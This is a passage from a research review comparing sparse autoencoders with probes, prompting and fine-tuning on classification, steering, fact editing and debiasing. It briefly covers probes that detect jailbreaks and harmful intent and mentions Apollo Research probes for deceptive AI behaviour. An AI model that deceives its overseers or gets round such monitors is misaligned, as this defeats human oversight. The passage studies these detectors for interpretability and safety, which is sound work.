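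Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the effect in stages. When every method saw only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When they gave the SAE probes the maximum over all tokens and left the baselines with the last token, the figure rose to 19.6%. They then built a better baseline, an attention-pooled probe, which computes

score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

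Here x_t is the activation at token t, and q and v are learned vectors. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v extracts the evidence from the heavily weighted tokens. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when this probe was available and both sides could use either pooled or last-token versions, selected on validation data.

These percentages come from few datasets. The paper gives the number of datasets as 60, but its results table lists 46, and the three win rates correspond to 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. The table below shows the AUC on four of these datasets, using an SAE with an L0 of 408.

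| Question | Last-token baseline | SAE, maximum over tokens | Attention-pooled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this tweet hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Is this place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Does this tweet express happiness? | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Are these two sentences logically unrelated? | 0.856 | 0.742 | 0.844 |

On the first three, most of the SAEs' apparent gain in the first two columns came from reading the whole text.

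However, many of these tasks leave little room for improvement. On 21 of the 46 datasets, logistic regression on the last token already has an AUC of at least 0.99. A low win rate on such tasks shows that the SAE isn't needed for them, but it is weaker evidence of how the SAE would do where ordinary probes struggle.

### The case for SAE classifiers

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the fullest positive report in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They tested Gemma Scope SAEs on detecting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), harmful prompts and toxic text in five languages. Their method differs from sparse probing in that they sum each latent's activation over all tokens, convert the sum to 1 if it exceeds 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fit a logistic regression to all the latents instead of a selected few.

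These classifiers reached F1 scores above 0.8 and often beat both baselines, TF-IDF (which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones) and a linear probe on the last token. They also transferred between languages better than the living-room latent did, with only moderate losses on toxicity.

Kantamneni and colleagues reply that the last-token probe is too weak a baseline, and their own pooling results support them. The SAE classifier uses every token while the probe uses only one, and this same mismatch raised the number of SAE wins from one to nine in their results. They also found that converting latents to zeros and ones made their SAE probes worse.

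The second part of the reply is less convincing. Kantamneni and colleagues applied the threshold of 1 to each latent's maximum, while Gallifant and colleagues applied it to the sum over tokens, which makes it much easier to exceed in a long text. They also did not use all the latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that both groups examined pooling, so pooling alone cannot account for the disagreement. Settling it would require a comparison with the same model, data, choice of latents and classifier. Running an attention-pooled probe on Gallifant and colleagues' data would be an easy first step.

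### Finding mistakes in the data

The most promising result for SAEs in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues came from CoLA, a dataset that labels English sentences as grammatical or not. One latent in a million-latent SAE had an AUC of 0.76 and appeared to fire on ungrammatical text. Many of its apparent errors were sentences such as "He will can go", which CoLA labels as grammatical.

To check the labels, Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority verdict as correct. By this standard, 25% of the labels were wrong, compared with the 13% that the dataset's creators had earlier found using human judges. They then trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them on the corrected ones. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent did best, a probe on 128 latents came second and logistic regression did much worse.

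This is weaker evidence for the latent than it sounds. The test keeps only sentences whose original label is wrong, so a classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would score zero, while random guessing would score 50%. This favors any classifier that learned less from the labels. The latent was less affected by the label errors, but over all the sentences it was only about as accurate at classifying grammar as the 128-latent probe and logistic regression, so it must have done worse than they did on the sentences with correct labels.

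Logistic regression could also find the labeling errors. Kantamneni and colleagues listed the sentences labeled "grammatical" that it most confidently classified as ungrammatical, and most of them were ungrammatical. One of the top five, "An example of these substances be tobacco", was also in the latent's top five.

The same thing happened with a dataset of human and ChatGPT text. A latent that fired mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. This exposed a flaw in the data, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts more often ended with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues then ran their logistic-regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

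SAEs still have an advantage here that accuracy comparisons don't measure. The researchers first found both problems by using the SAE, and Kantamneni and Engels say that the existing tools for browsing latents made the work considerably easier. They also doubt that their alternative would catch a flaw that was only the second or third most important cue, because a probe gives a single direction instead of an SAE's list of latents, which researchers can inspect one by one.

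### Detecting harmful intent

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a more detailed contest on one safety task. They trained probes to detect whether a user wants something harmful. The label depends on the request, not the model's reply, so a harmful request still counts as harmful when a jailbreak gets the model to comply. Two team members, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the 113-dataset study, so the two studies are not fully independent. However, the team had also built Gemma Scope and had good reason to hope that SAEs would win.

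The researchers predicted that a probe on a few latents would generalise better to unfamiliar prompts, because a dense probe has more capacity to pick up accidental cues. The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. The researchers added jailbreak text to some harmful requests and made some prompts harmless by changing the task, for example by asking how many words a dangerous-looking request contains. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

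The dense linear probe was close to perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts, and the best single latent did worse. The team suspected that the original SAEs had been trained on too little chat, so they trained them further on real conversations. This helped a good deal, but the best latent still did worse than the dense probe. With five or more latents, the SAE probe was almost perfect on familiar prompts, but its performance dropped more than the dense probe's on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

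While inspecting an early version of the data, the team noticed that one of the best latents simply detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the dense probe benefited from the correction of a flaw that the SAE had revealed. They think they could probably have found such flaws without SAEs, given more time.

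Information lost in reconstruction seems to explain part of the gap, since a dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction did slightly worse than one trained on the original activation. The rest is harder to explain. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single feature, or it may have such a feature that the SAE missed. Sam Marks objected in the comments that even a perfect SAE might not beat a dense probe on such a test. Smith and colleagues mention similar results from Apollo Research, whose linear probes for deceptive behaviour outperformed SAE probes.

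A linear probe that copes with new jailbreaks may still fail on other kinds of unfamiliar data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests linear probes and SAEs on artificial data in which certain combinations of features appear only in the test data, and both fail. The probe fails because a feature can look linearly readable in the combinations seen during training but stop being so in new ones. The experiment also includes an oracle that knows the true directions and works out the active features separately for each example. The oracle gives a better estimate of the best that sparse methods could do than a linear probe would.

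### From a contest to a ranking

Kantamneni and colleagues also used their datasets to compare SAE designs with each other. They tested SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on Gemma-2-2B. These covered eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU design and an updated version of it to Matryoshka. For each design, they averaged the AUC over all datasets with k = 16 and kept the best result across sparsity levels. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the spread in the data.

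This means that more than a year of better reconstruction brought no clear benefit on these tasks. The designs may still differ in how good they are for probing, because eight points can establish only a strong trend, and with 16 latents to choose from, a probe can do well even if a mediocre SAE splits a concept among several of them.

The 113 datasets then became sae-probes, the test that SAEBench adopted after its publication and that Chanin found the most reliable of those he audited. Its software, the *SAE Probes Benchmark*, repackages the study's code to run on any SAE in a common format. It includes the baselines, but as a separate command that writes to separate files. The documentation's "most standard" use is scoring an SAE in normal conditions, which produces no baseline score. The documentation describes no setting for label noise or shifted test sets, and no step that runs the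 quiver.

Kantamneni and colleagues built the sae-probes dataset collection to find out whether SAEs add anything to ordinary methods. Its standard use no longer addresses that question, because a researcher can use it to rank two SAEs without learning how logistic regression did on the same datasets.

Some of the tasks also measure less than their names suggest. A single latent has an AUC of about 0.99 on the three news-topic datasets from AG News, a collection of news articles, but Kantamneni and colleagues list it among the latents that succeed by detecting text length. The same latent gets a perfect score on a task of identifying short texts. An SAE can therefore score well on the news-topic tasks without having a latent for any of the topics.

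*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains classifiers on 20 selected SAE latents for four tasks involving sentiment, emotion and news topics. It compares them with probes on the full activation, on the activation without its first principal component, on that component alone, and on 20 active latents chosen at random. The full-activation probe is the competing method for these tasks, and the random latents show how much of a score depends on the selection.

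## Steering benchmarks that include other methods

Probing only reads a model's activations, whereas steering pushes its output towards a chosen concept, for example so that it brings up the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the question. Many people hope to use SAEs for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares them on this task with prompting, fine-tuning and other ways of editing activations. SAEs did far worse than prompting, and much of the debate since has been about whether the test used the right latents.

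### How AxBench makes and scores its tests

AxBench starts from a list of concept descriptions. Wu and colleagues took theirs from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations". They sampled 500 concepts for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, using the instruction-tuned versions of both models.

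For each concept, GPT-4o-mini generates 72 positive training examples by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into every answer. The 72 negative examples are Gemma's own answers to other instructions, with no concept requested. The detection test adds harder negatives, which use a related word in an unrelated sense. For a concept about rivers, one might mention a bank that lends money. The training data cost less than one cent per concept.

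In the detection task, each method scores new passages for the presence of the concept, and the result is an AUC. In the steering task, the model answers ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a public set of user requests, while the method pushes it towards the concept. GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether the concept appears (C), whether the answer relates to the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

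score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give two examples in *Steering LLMs?*. A model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about excessive drinking. The answer got C = 2, I = 2 and F = 1, for a score of 1.5. A model steered towards China answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer got C = 2, I = 0 and F = 1, so its score was 0.

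Stronger steering usually makes answers less relevant. The benchmark therefore tests each activation method at 14 strengths per concept, using five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score the method.

### The contestants and the results

For prompting, a language model turns the concept into an instruction, and the software puts this in front of the user's request. There are three kinds of fine-tuning. SFT changes all the model's weights, LoRA trains small matrices that are added to the weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to the activations. The other methods add one vector to the activation h at a single layer:

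h′ = h + αw

Here w is the direction and α is the strength. Difference in means sets w to the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones. The linear probe uses the weights of a trained classifier. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. SSV trains a vector only to make the positive answers more likely. PCA uses a principal component of the activations, and LAT uses a principal component of the differences between activations. The SAE method uses the decoder direction of one latent.

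| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Detection AUC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | – |
| SFT (20 concepts) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
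| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
| SAE-A | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.917 |
| LAT | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.940 |
| SSV | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.912 |

Prompting scores four to eight times as high as the SAE. Difference in means also scores higher than the SAE, though at layer 31 it does better on only 52% of concepts. The SAE steers better than the linear probe, even though the probe was trained on labelled examples and is one of the best methods for detecting concepts. Evidently, a direction can be good for detecting a concept without being good for steering.

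The detection results are harder to interpret. Logistic regression on word counts, without Gemma's activations, gets an average AUC of 0.914, so the texts are easy to tell apart. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so detectors trained on these examples may partly be learning which model wrote each text, an advantage that an SAE latent chosen without them cannot have.

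### Three explanations for a poor score

AxBench takes each concept from the label of an SAE latent, and its SAE method steers with that latent instead of searching for a better one. Wu and colleagues collected the labels from Neuronpedia in November 2024, and GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini wrote most of them. A wrong label puts only the SAE method at a disadvantage, even though the setup seems to favor SAEs by guaranteeing each concept a latent that supposedly matches it. Every other method works from the label's text or from texts written to fit it, while the SAE method has to use a latent that may do something else.

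Write s(j, c) for the score when latent j steers towards concept c. AxBench measures s(j_c, c), where j_c is the latent labelled c. A low score could have three causes:

- **Bad directions:** s(j, c) is low for every latent j, so the SAE has nothing that steers towards c.
- **Bad selection:** another latent would steer well towards c, but the test uses j_c.
- **Bad labels:** j_c steers well, but towards a concept that its label doesn't describe.

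Only bad directions would be a fault of the SAE. Better software for searching and describing latents could fix the other two problems. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the result, because automatic labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

AxBench tested one remedy, SAE-A, which ignores the labels and uses the 144 training examples to find the latent that best detects the concept. This raised the average detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Choosing a latent by when it fires therefore did not solve the steering problem, possibly in part because detection depends on the encoder, while this kind of steering uses only the decoder direction.

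Other details of the set-up do not explain the low scores either. Some researchers steer by clamping, which fixes a latent at a chosen value instead of adding its direction, but this did worse on average. The SAEs for the 2B model were trained on the version without instruction tuning, which could have lowered their scores, but SAE scores were about as low on the 9B model, whose SAEs were trained on the tuned version.

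A single vector can steer well on AxBench. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists later AxBench results, including a method that trains one vector per concept for one layer. It scores 0.892 at layer 20 of the 9B model, where the SAE scores 0.191. So there is a good steering direction for many of these concepts, but the latent that AxBench uses usually doesn't have it. These results don't show whether some other latent does.

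Some evidence suggests that certain latents have poor steering directions, regardless of their labels. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each latent had to be amplified to produce a fixed effect. The required strength was partly predictable from how close the latent's decoder direction was to those of other latents, with absolute rank correlations of up to 0.55. On Qwen3-8B, however, the geometry predicted only whether a latent could steer at all, and the prediction weakened in the deep layers of both models.

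### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that some latents mainly respond to patterns in the input, while others mainly change what the model writes next. One latent fires on words like "primary". When they amplified it strongly after "She saw a", the model kept repeating "school". When they amplified another latent, which promotes the word "hair", the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

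They find the second kind with an output score, which needs no labelled data:

1. Compare the latent's decoder direction with the model's vocabulary, and list the 20 tokens that it promotes most.
2. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the latent.
3. Take the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and compute (1 − r/V) × p, where r is its rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary.
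4. Subtract the value of the same expression without amplification.

Most latents scored high on one role and almost zero on the other. Latents with high output scores were mostly in later layers. Arad and colleagues then ran tests on AxBench's concepts for the 9B model, excluding latents with output scores below a threshold.

| Latents included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
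| All, in the new experiment | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Much of what Arad and colleagues describe as a two- to threefold improvement appears before any filtering. In their experiment, filtering raises the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The rest comes from changes to the test. They used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a different sample of instructions. They also averaged each rating over a concept's five answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer first.

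That change of order can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose one answer mentions the concept but ignores the instruction (C = 2, I = 0, F = 2), and another does the reverse (C = 0, I = 2, F = 2). Both are failures, and AxBench would give them an average of 0. Averaging the ratings first gives C = 1, I = 1 and F = 2, which scores 1.2. The older scores for LoRA and prompting did not get this benefit.

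Filtering also changes which concepts are in the test, because a concept whose latent fails the threshold drops out of the SAE's average but stays in the other methods' averages. Someone who wants to steer towards one of the missing concepts gets no replacement latent. The experiment shows that the directions are not all bad and that a test that takes little compute can identify many of the useful ones, but it does not show that the SAE contains a good latent for most of AxBench's concepts.

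*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives more direct evidence of bad latent selection. A common method ranks latents by how strongly their activity correlates with the desired behaviour and takes the top few, but across several tasks this did not find the best set for steering. Latents whose directions resembled that of a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, so searching only the top of the ranking can miss useful ones.

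### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen changed both how latents are selected and how they are labelled. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired, and tested how well this share predicted each tag. They scored the predictions with a version of F1 that treats each tag as if only one post in a thousand had it, so false positives lower the score sharply. They dropped rare tags and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag from each forum, using the tag as the latent's new label.

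On several forums, these latents scored about as high as LoRA does in AxBench. A hundred random latents with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as low as in the original study, so a more lenient judge or a different way of steering is unlikely to explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that choosing a separate strength for each latent raised their scores, but AxBench already did that for each concept.

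The method uses a good deal of supervision. Users supplied the tags on thousands of posts, and Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the settings according to how well the resulting latents steered. They tuned on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums are a fairer test. The SAEs were trained without labels and still contribute to the result, but here the SAE user has labels too, like users of the other methods.

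The comparison with LoRA is also weaker than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen quoted AxBench's LoRA scores, which come from different layers and concepts, instead of training LoRA on their own concepts. "Baseball" is an easier target than many Neuronpedia labels. Prompting improved clearly when it used the tags, and LoRA might have improved too.

Prompting still outperformed SAE steering when Jørgensen and Hansen ran it on the same tags and instructions, and they acknowledge that SAE steering is "not fully competitive" with it. Their paper's title says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, which is true only of some of the scores quoted from AxBench. On the concept rating alone, the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed. The latents usually produced the topic named by the tag, so most of the remaining gap must come from answers that were less fluent or less relevant. Jørgensen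 and Hansen call SAE steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model.

To separate the effect of selection from that of labelling, they also compared their chosen latents with random ones, using the original Neuronpedia labels for both. The chosen latents still steered better, even without the output-score filter, so better labels cannot be the whole explanation. They do not separately estimate how much the new labels add. Some failures may also be errors by the judge. When a latent labelled "cavalry" made the model write about a hungry horse, the judge rated the concept 0.

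These results count against the idea that all SAE directions are bad for steering, at least in Gemma. But Jørgensen and Hansen searched for pairs of latents and tags that matched well, so they chose the concepts along with the latents. The results therefore show that some concepts have good latents, but not that a given concept will have one. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a public set of SAEs, and did not find out why.

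Measuring bad directions properly would require fixing a concept in advance, trying many latents on one set of instructions, and scoring the best latent on a different set. None of these studies does this for AxBench's concepts.

A fixed list of concepts makes it hard to compare unsupervised methods fairly, because two such methods rarely discover the same concepts. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) therefore tests each unsupervised method on the concepts it found, and trains difference in means on each list for comparison. This is fairer to the unsupervised methods, but it doesn't test whether they can steer towards a concept that a user has already chosen.

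### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEBench's interpretability score predicts how well an SAE steers a model. If it did, designers could use the suite to choose an SAE for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) at six levels of sparsity on each of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B). For each SAE, they computed the interpretability score from 1,000 latents and ran an AxBench-style steering test on 100 of those latents.

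They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of SAEs:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

Over all 4,005 pairs of SAEs, Kendall's τ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Apart from a small adjustment for ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

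This modest correlation partly reflects differences in sparsity. Among SAEs with similar L0, the average correlation was 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation was highest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and slightly negative at an L0 of 520. A weak relation is not surprising, since Chanin's experiment with shuffled decoders showed that automated interpretability scores do not depend on the decoder directions used for steering.

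Wang and colleagues then asked whether the relation was weak because most latents steer badly. They selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the probability of the model's most likely next token (the "confidence test" in the table).

| Mean steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled latents | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
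| Selected by the confidence test | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report that the new test improves on the output score by 52.52%. That figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over unselected latents. In the table, the new test's means are 13 to 41% higher than the output score's. Part of the advantage may be luck, because they formed several groups of latents for each SAE, measured how well each group steered, and kept the best.

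After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that interpretability does not predict steering performance among the most effective latents. This may be right, but choosing the best of several small groups also adds noise to the steering scores, which by itself would weaken a correlation.

The choice of latent mattered more than the choice of SAE design. Before latents were selected, the best and worst designs on any one model differed by at most 0.062 in steering score, while selecting latents with the confidence test raised the average by 0.15 to 0.23. In AxBench, prompting scores 0.58 to 0.88 higher than the SAE at layer 20. AxBench uses different concepts, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but choosing the best of the five designs would still close little of that gap.

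### Later contestants and side effects

Prompting no longer has the highest score on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte observed that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas most steering methods change them equally at every token. They trained small interventions at every layer to imitate the changes a prompt makes. On AxBench's layer-20 concepts, these interventions scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. They scored higher because they expressed the concept more strongly, but they made the 2B model's answers noticeably less relevant.

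AxBench counts only two kinds of damage, irrelevance and loss of fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader suite, SteerScope, which also checks knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. It covers 23 methods, including both of AxBench's SAE methods, prompting and LoRA. As a null control, it also runs difference in means on randomly divided examples.

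Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more damage on average. On the 9B model, Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept rating by 1.30 points but caused an average loss of 0.12 across 11 normalised measures. The detailed comparison across languages for the 2B model leaves out methods that improved the overall score by less than 0.1, including both SAE methods. SteerScope also takes its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so its SAE results are open to the same objection about labels as AxBench's.

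## Contests in editing, debiasing and unlearning

Correcting a fact, removing a bias or deleting dangerous knowledge must leave the rest of the model unchanged, whereas steering only has to bring a concept into the model's output. SAEs ought to suit these three tasks, because a user could in principle change the latent for one concept and leave the others alone. SAEBench covers all three, with RAVEL, SCR and the unlearning metric, but omits most of the methods that compete with SAEs on them.

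### Changing one fact about a city

Before SAEBench, *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) used RAVEL to compare four public SAEs with two other methods. Chaudhary and Geiger tried to change the country the model assigns to a city without changing the continent, and the reverse. GPT-2 small is poor at geography, so they kept only 40 cities whose country and continent it could name when given five examples.

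As in SAEBench's version, a trained mask selected which units to copy from one city's activation to another's. The units were an SAE's latents, the raw channels of the residual stream (which Chaudhary and Geiger call neurons), or directions learned by distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS starts with a random rotation of the activation space and trains it until copying some of the rotated dimensions changes the right fact. All the methods had the same labelled examples and the same access to the model, but only DAS could use the labels to build its units rather than just to choose among existing ones.

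The table shows the scores for changing the country, each an average of the country and continent accuracies.

| Units | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 94 |
| Raw channels | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Joseph Bloom's ReLU SAE | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo Research's two SAEs | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 |

Only the TopK SAE performed about as well as the raw channels. With about 320 test edits per attribute, differences of two or three points are within the noise.

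The mask on raw channels and the TopK SAE tied, but neither seems to have separated a city's country from its continent. At layer 1, the raw-channel mask copied 89% of the channels and gave the right country 96% of the time, but the right continent only 46% of the time. Copying the whole activation would have much the same effect, because the continent would stay correct only when both cities were on the same one. The TopK SAE's mask copied about 70% of the active latents, and its accuracies were nearly identical (95% and 51%). The DAS result shows that directions separating the two facts do exist.

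Some SAEs also lost information before any edit. When GPT-2 ran on the reconstruction from Bloom's SAE at layer 1, it kept only about half of its knowledge of these cities. Karvonen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in SAEBench's version of RAVEL by adding the reconstruction error back after the edit, but this often lowered the score by about 0.02, so they left the error out.

### The same contest on larger models

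The earlier comparison used GPT-2 small and SAEs from 2024, which are now dated. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with newer SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and added tasks that involve some reasoning. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests whether a method can find a causal variable, a quantity that the model is thought to compute on the way to its answer.

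One such variable is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Suppose the correct answer is fourth in one question and first in another. If a method has found the units that hold the position, copying their values from the second question to the first should make the model give the letter of the first option. The score is the percentage of such edits that have the predicted effect. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers. The first two columns come from school science questions and the other three from RAVEL.

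| Units | Answer position | Answer letter | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 76 | 88 | 75 | 57 | 62 |
| Raw channels | 63 | 82 | 66 | 53 | 54 |
| Principal components | 64 | 78 | 63 | 47 | 50 |
| SAE latents | 54 | 70 | 64 | 49 | 53 |
| Whole activation | 43 | 63 | 48 | 49 | 45 |

Raw channels had a higher average score than SAE latents in every MIB comparison of the two, on both models. The gap was one to four points on city facts and nine to fourteen on the science questions. On two-digit addition, no method found the "carry the one" variable in Gemma, perhaps because the model does not compute it.

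Mueller and colleagues describe SAE latents as the worst units "across the board" apart from the whole activation, except on one task that had few examples. But in their table, the latents did slightly better than principal components on city facts in both models. In Gemma, with each method at its best layer, the latents also beat raw channels by one point on continent and language, though they lost by nine on country.

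As in the GPT-2 experiment, the masks and DAS were all trained on the same labelled prompts, so the usual advantage of an SAE, that it needs no labels, did not apply. Using the raw channels also required no SAE.

SAEBench's RAVEL score would reveal only part of this result. Its charts include principal components, and its supervised skyline of 0.87, from a version of DAS, shows that better directions exist. But it has no mask on raw channels, so a reader would not learn that this alternative, which needs the least compute, does as well as an SAE or better. Mueller and colleagues go too far in saying that SAEBench can evaluate only SAEs, because its software can process raw channels as easily as principal components.

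DAS no longer has the best results on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes later entries that used non-linear functions to find causal variables and improved substantially on earlier results. SAEBench's skyline uses linear directions, so it may understate how well supervised methods can now perform.

### SHIFT

An SAE is more likely to be useful when the labels that DAS needs do not exist. Marks, Rager and colleagues designed a debiasing method called SHIFT for this situation in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). In their test case, later the basis of SAEBench's SCR metric, a classifier has to distinguish professors from nurses after training only on male professors and female nurses. More training on the same data cannot fix the classifier, because gender predicts the labels perfectly.

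SHIFT works as follows:

1. Train the biased classifier on the model's activations.
2. Find the SAE latents, at many places in the model, that contribute most to its accuracy.
3. Have a person look at the texts that activate each latent and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
4. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
5. Optionally, train the classifier again with those latents still at zero.

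In Pythia-70M, step 2 produced 67 latents, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant. They used no gender labels and no biographies of male nurses or female professors, but they needed SAEs trained on a great deal of ordinary text and a person to recognise gender when it appeared.

They also tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because hardly any of the neurons were interpretable enough to judge. Instead, they let the neuron method use the balanced test data to choose the 55 neurons most responsible for the gender bias. Even with this unfair advantage, it did much worse than SHIFT.

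### Deleting the gendered words

A much simpler method worked about as well. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a blog post, describes deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biased biographies and training an ordinary linear probe on the rest. The table compares the result with those from Marks and colleagues. All the methods used the biased training set, and the second column lists what else each needed. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups (such as male nurses).

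| Method | Extra information | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | A list of concepts | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | SAEs and a person's judgement of 67 latents | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | The same | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Removal of 55 neurons | Balanced data with gender labels | 75.5% | 41.5% |
| Word deletion, probe at layer 1 | A list of gendered words | 93.7% | 89.2% |
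| Word deletion, probe at layer 4 | The same | 86.5% | not given |
| Oracle | Balanced data with profession labels | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Word deletion needs no SAE, and its user needs to know only that gender is the problem. But its advantage over SHIFT is less certain than it looks from the best row. SHIFT's classifier used layer 4, where word deletion did worse than SHIFT. Someone with only the biased data would have no obvious way to find out that layer 1 was better, because almost any probe looks accurate on those biographies. However, on a different model, a probe trained directly on the token embeddings also reached 92.7% after word deletion, so the good result was not confined to one layer of one model.

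The post also tested whether SHIFT itself was mainly removing words. Zeroing only the ten latents at the embedding layer, before the model has done any processing, gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Zeroing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. So zeroing the ten word-level latents accounted for most of the improvement for the worst group, but zeroing the others also helped substantially.

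### What survives of the case for SHIFT

Sam Marks, SHIFT's lead author, accepts that the task was easier than he had thought. He wrote in an online exchange that the result makes him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder cases. He still believes the conceptual argument that an SAE may let people remove a bias they know about, even without labelled data that isolates it. The only other methods he knows of that can do this are concept bottleneck methods.

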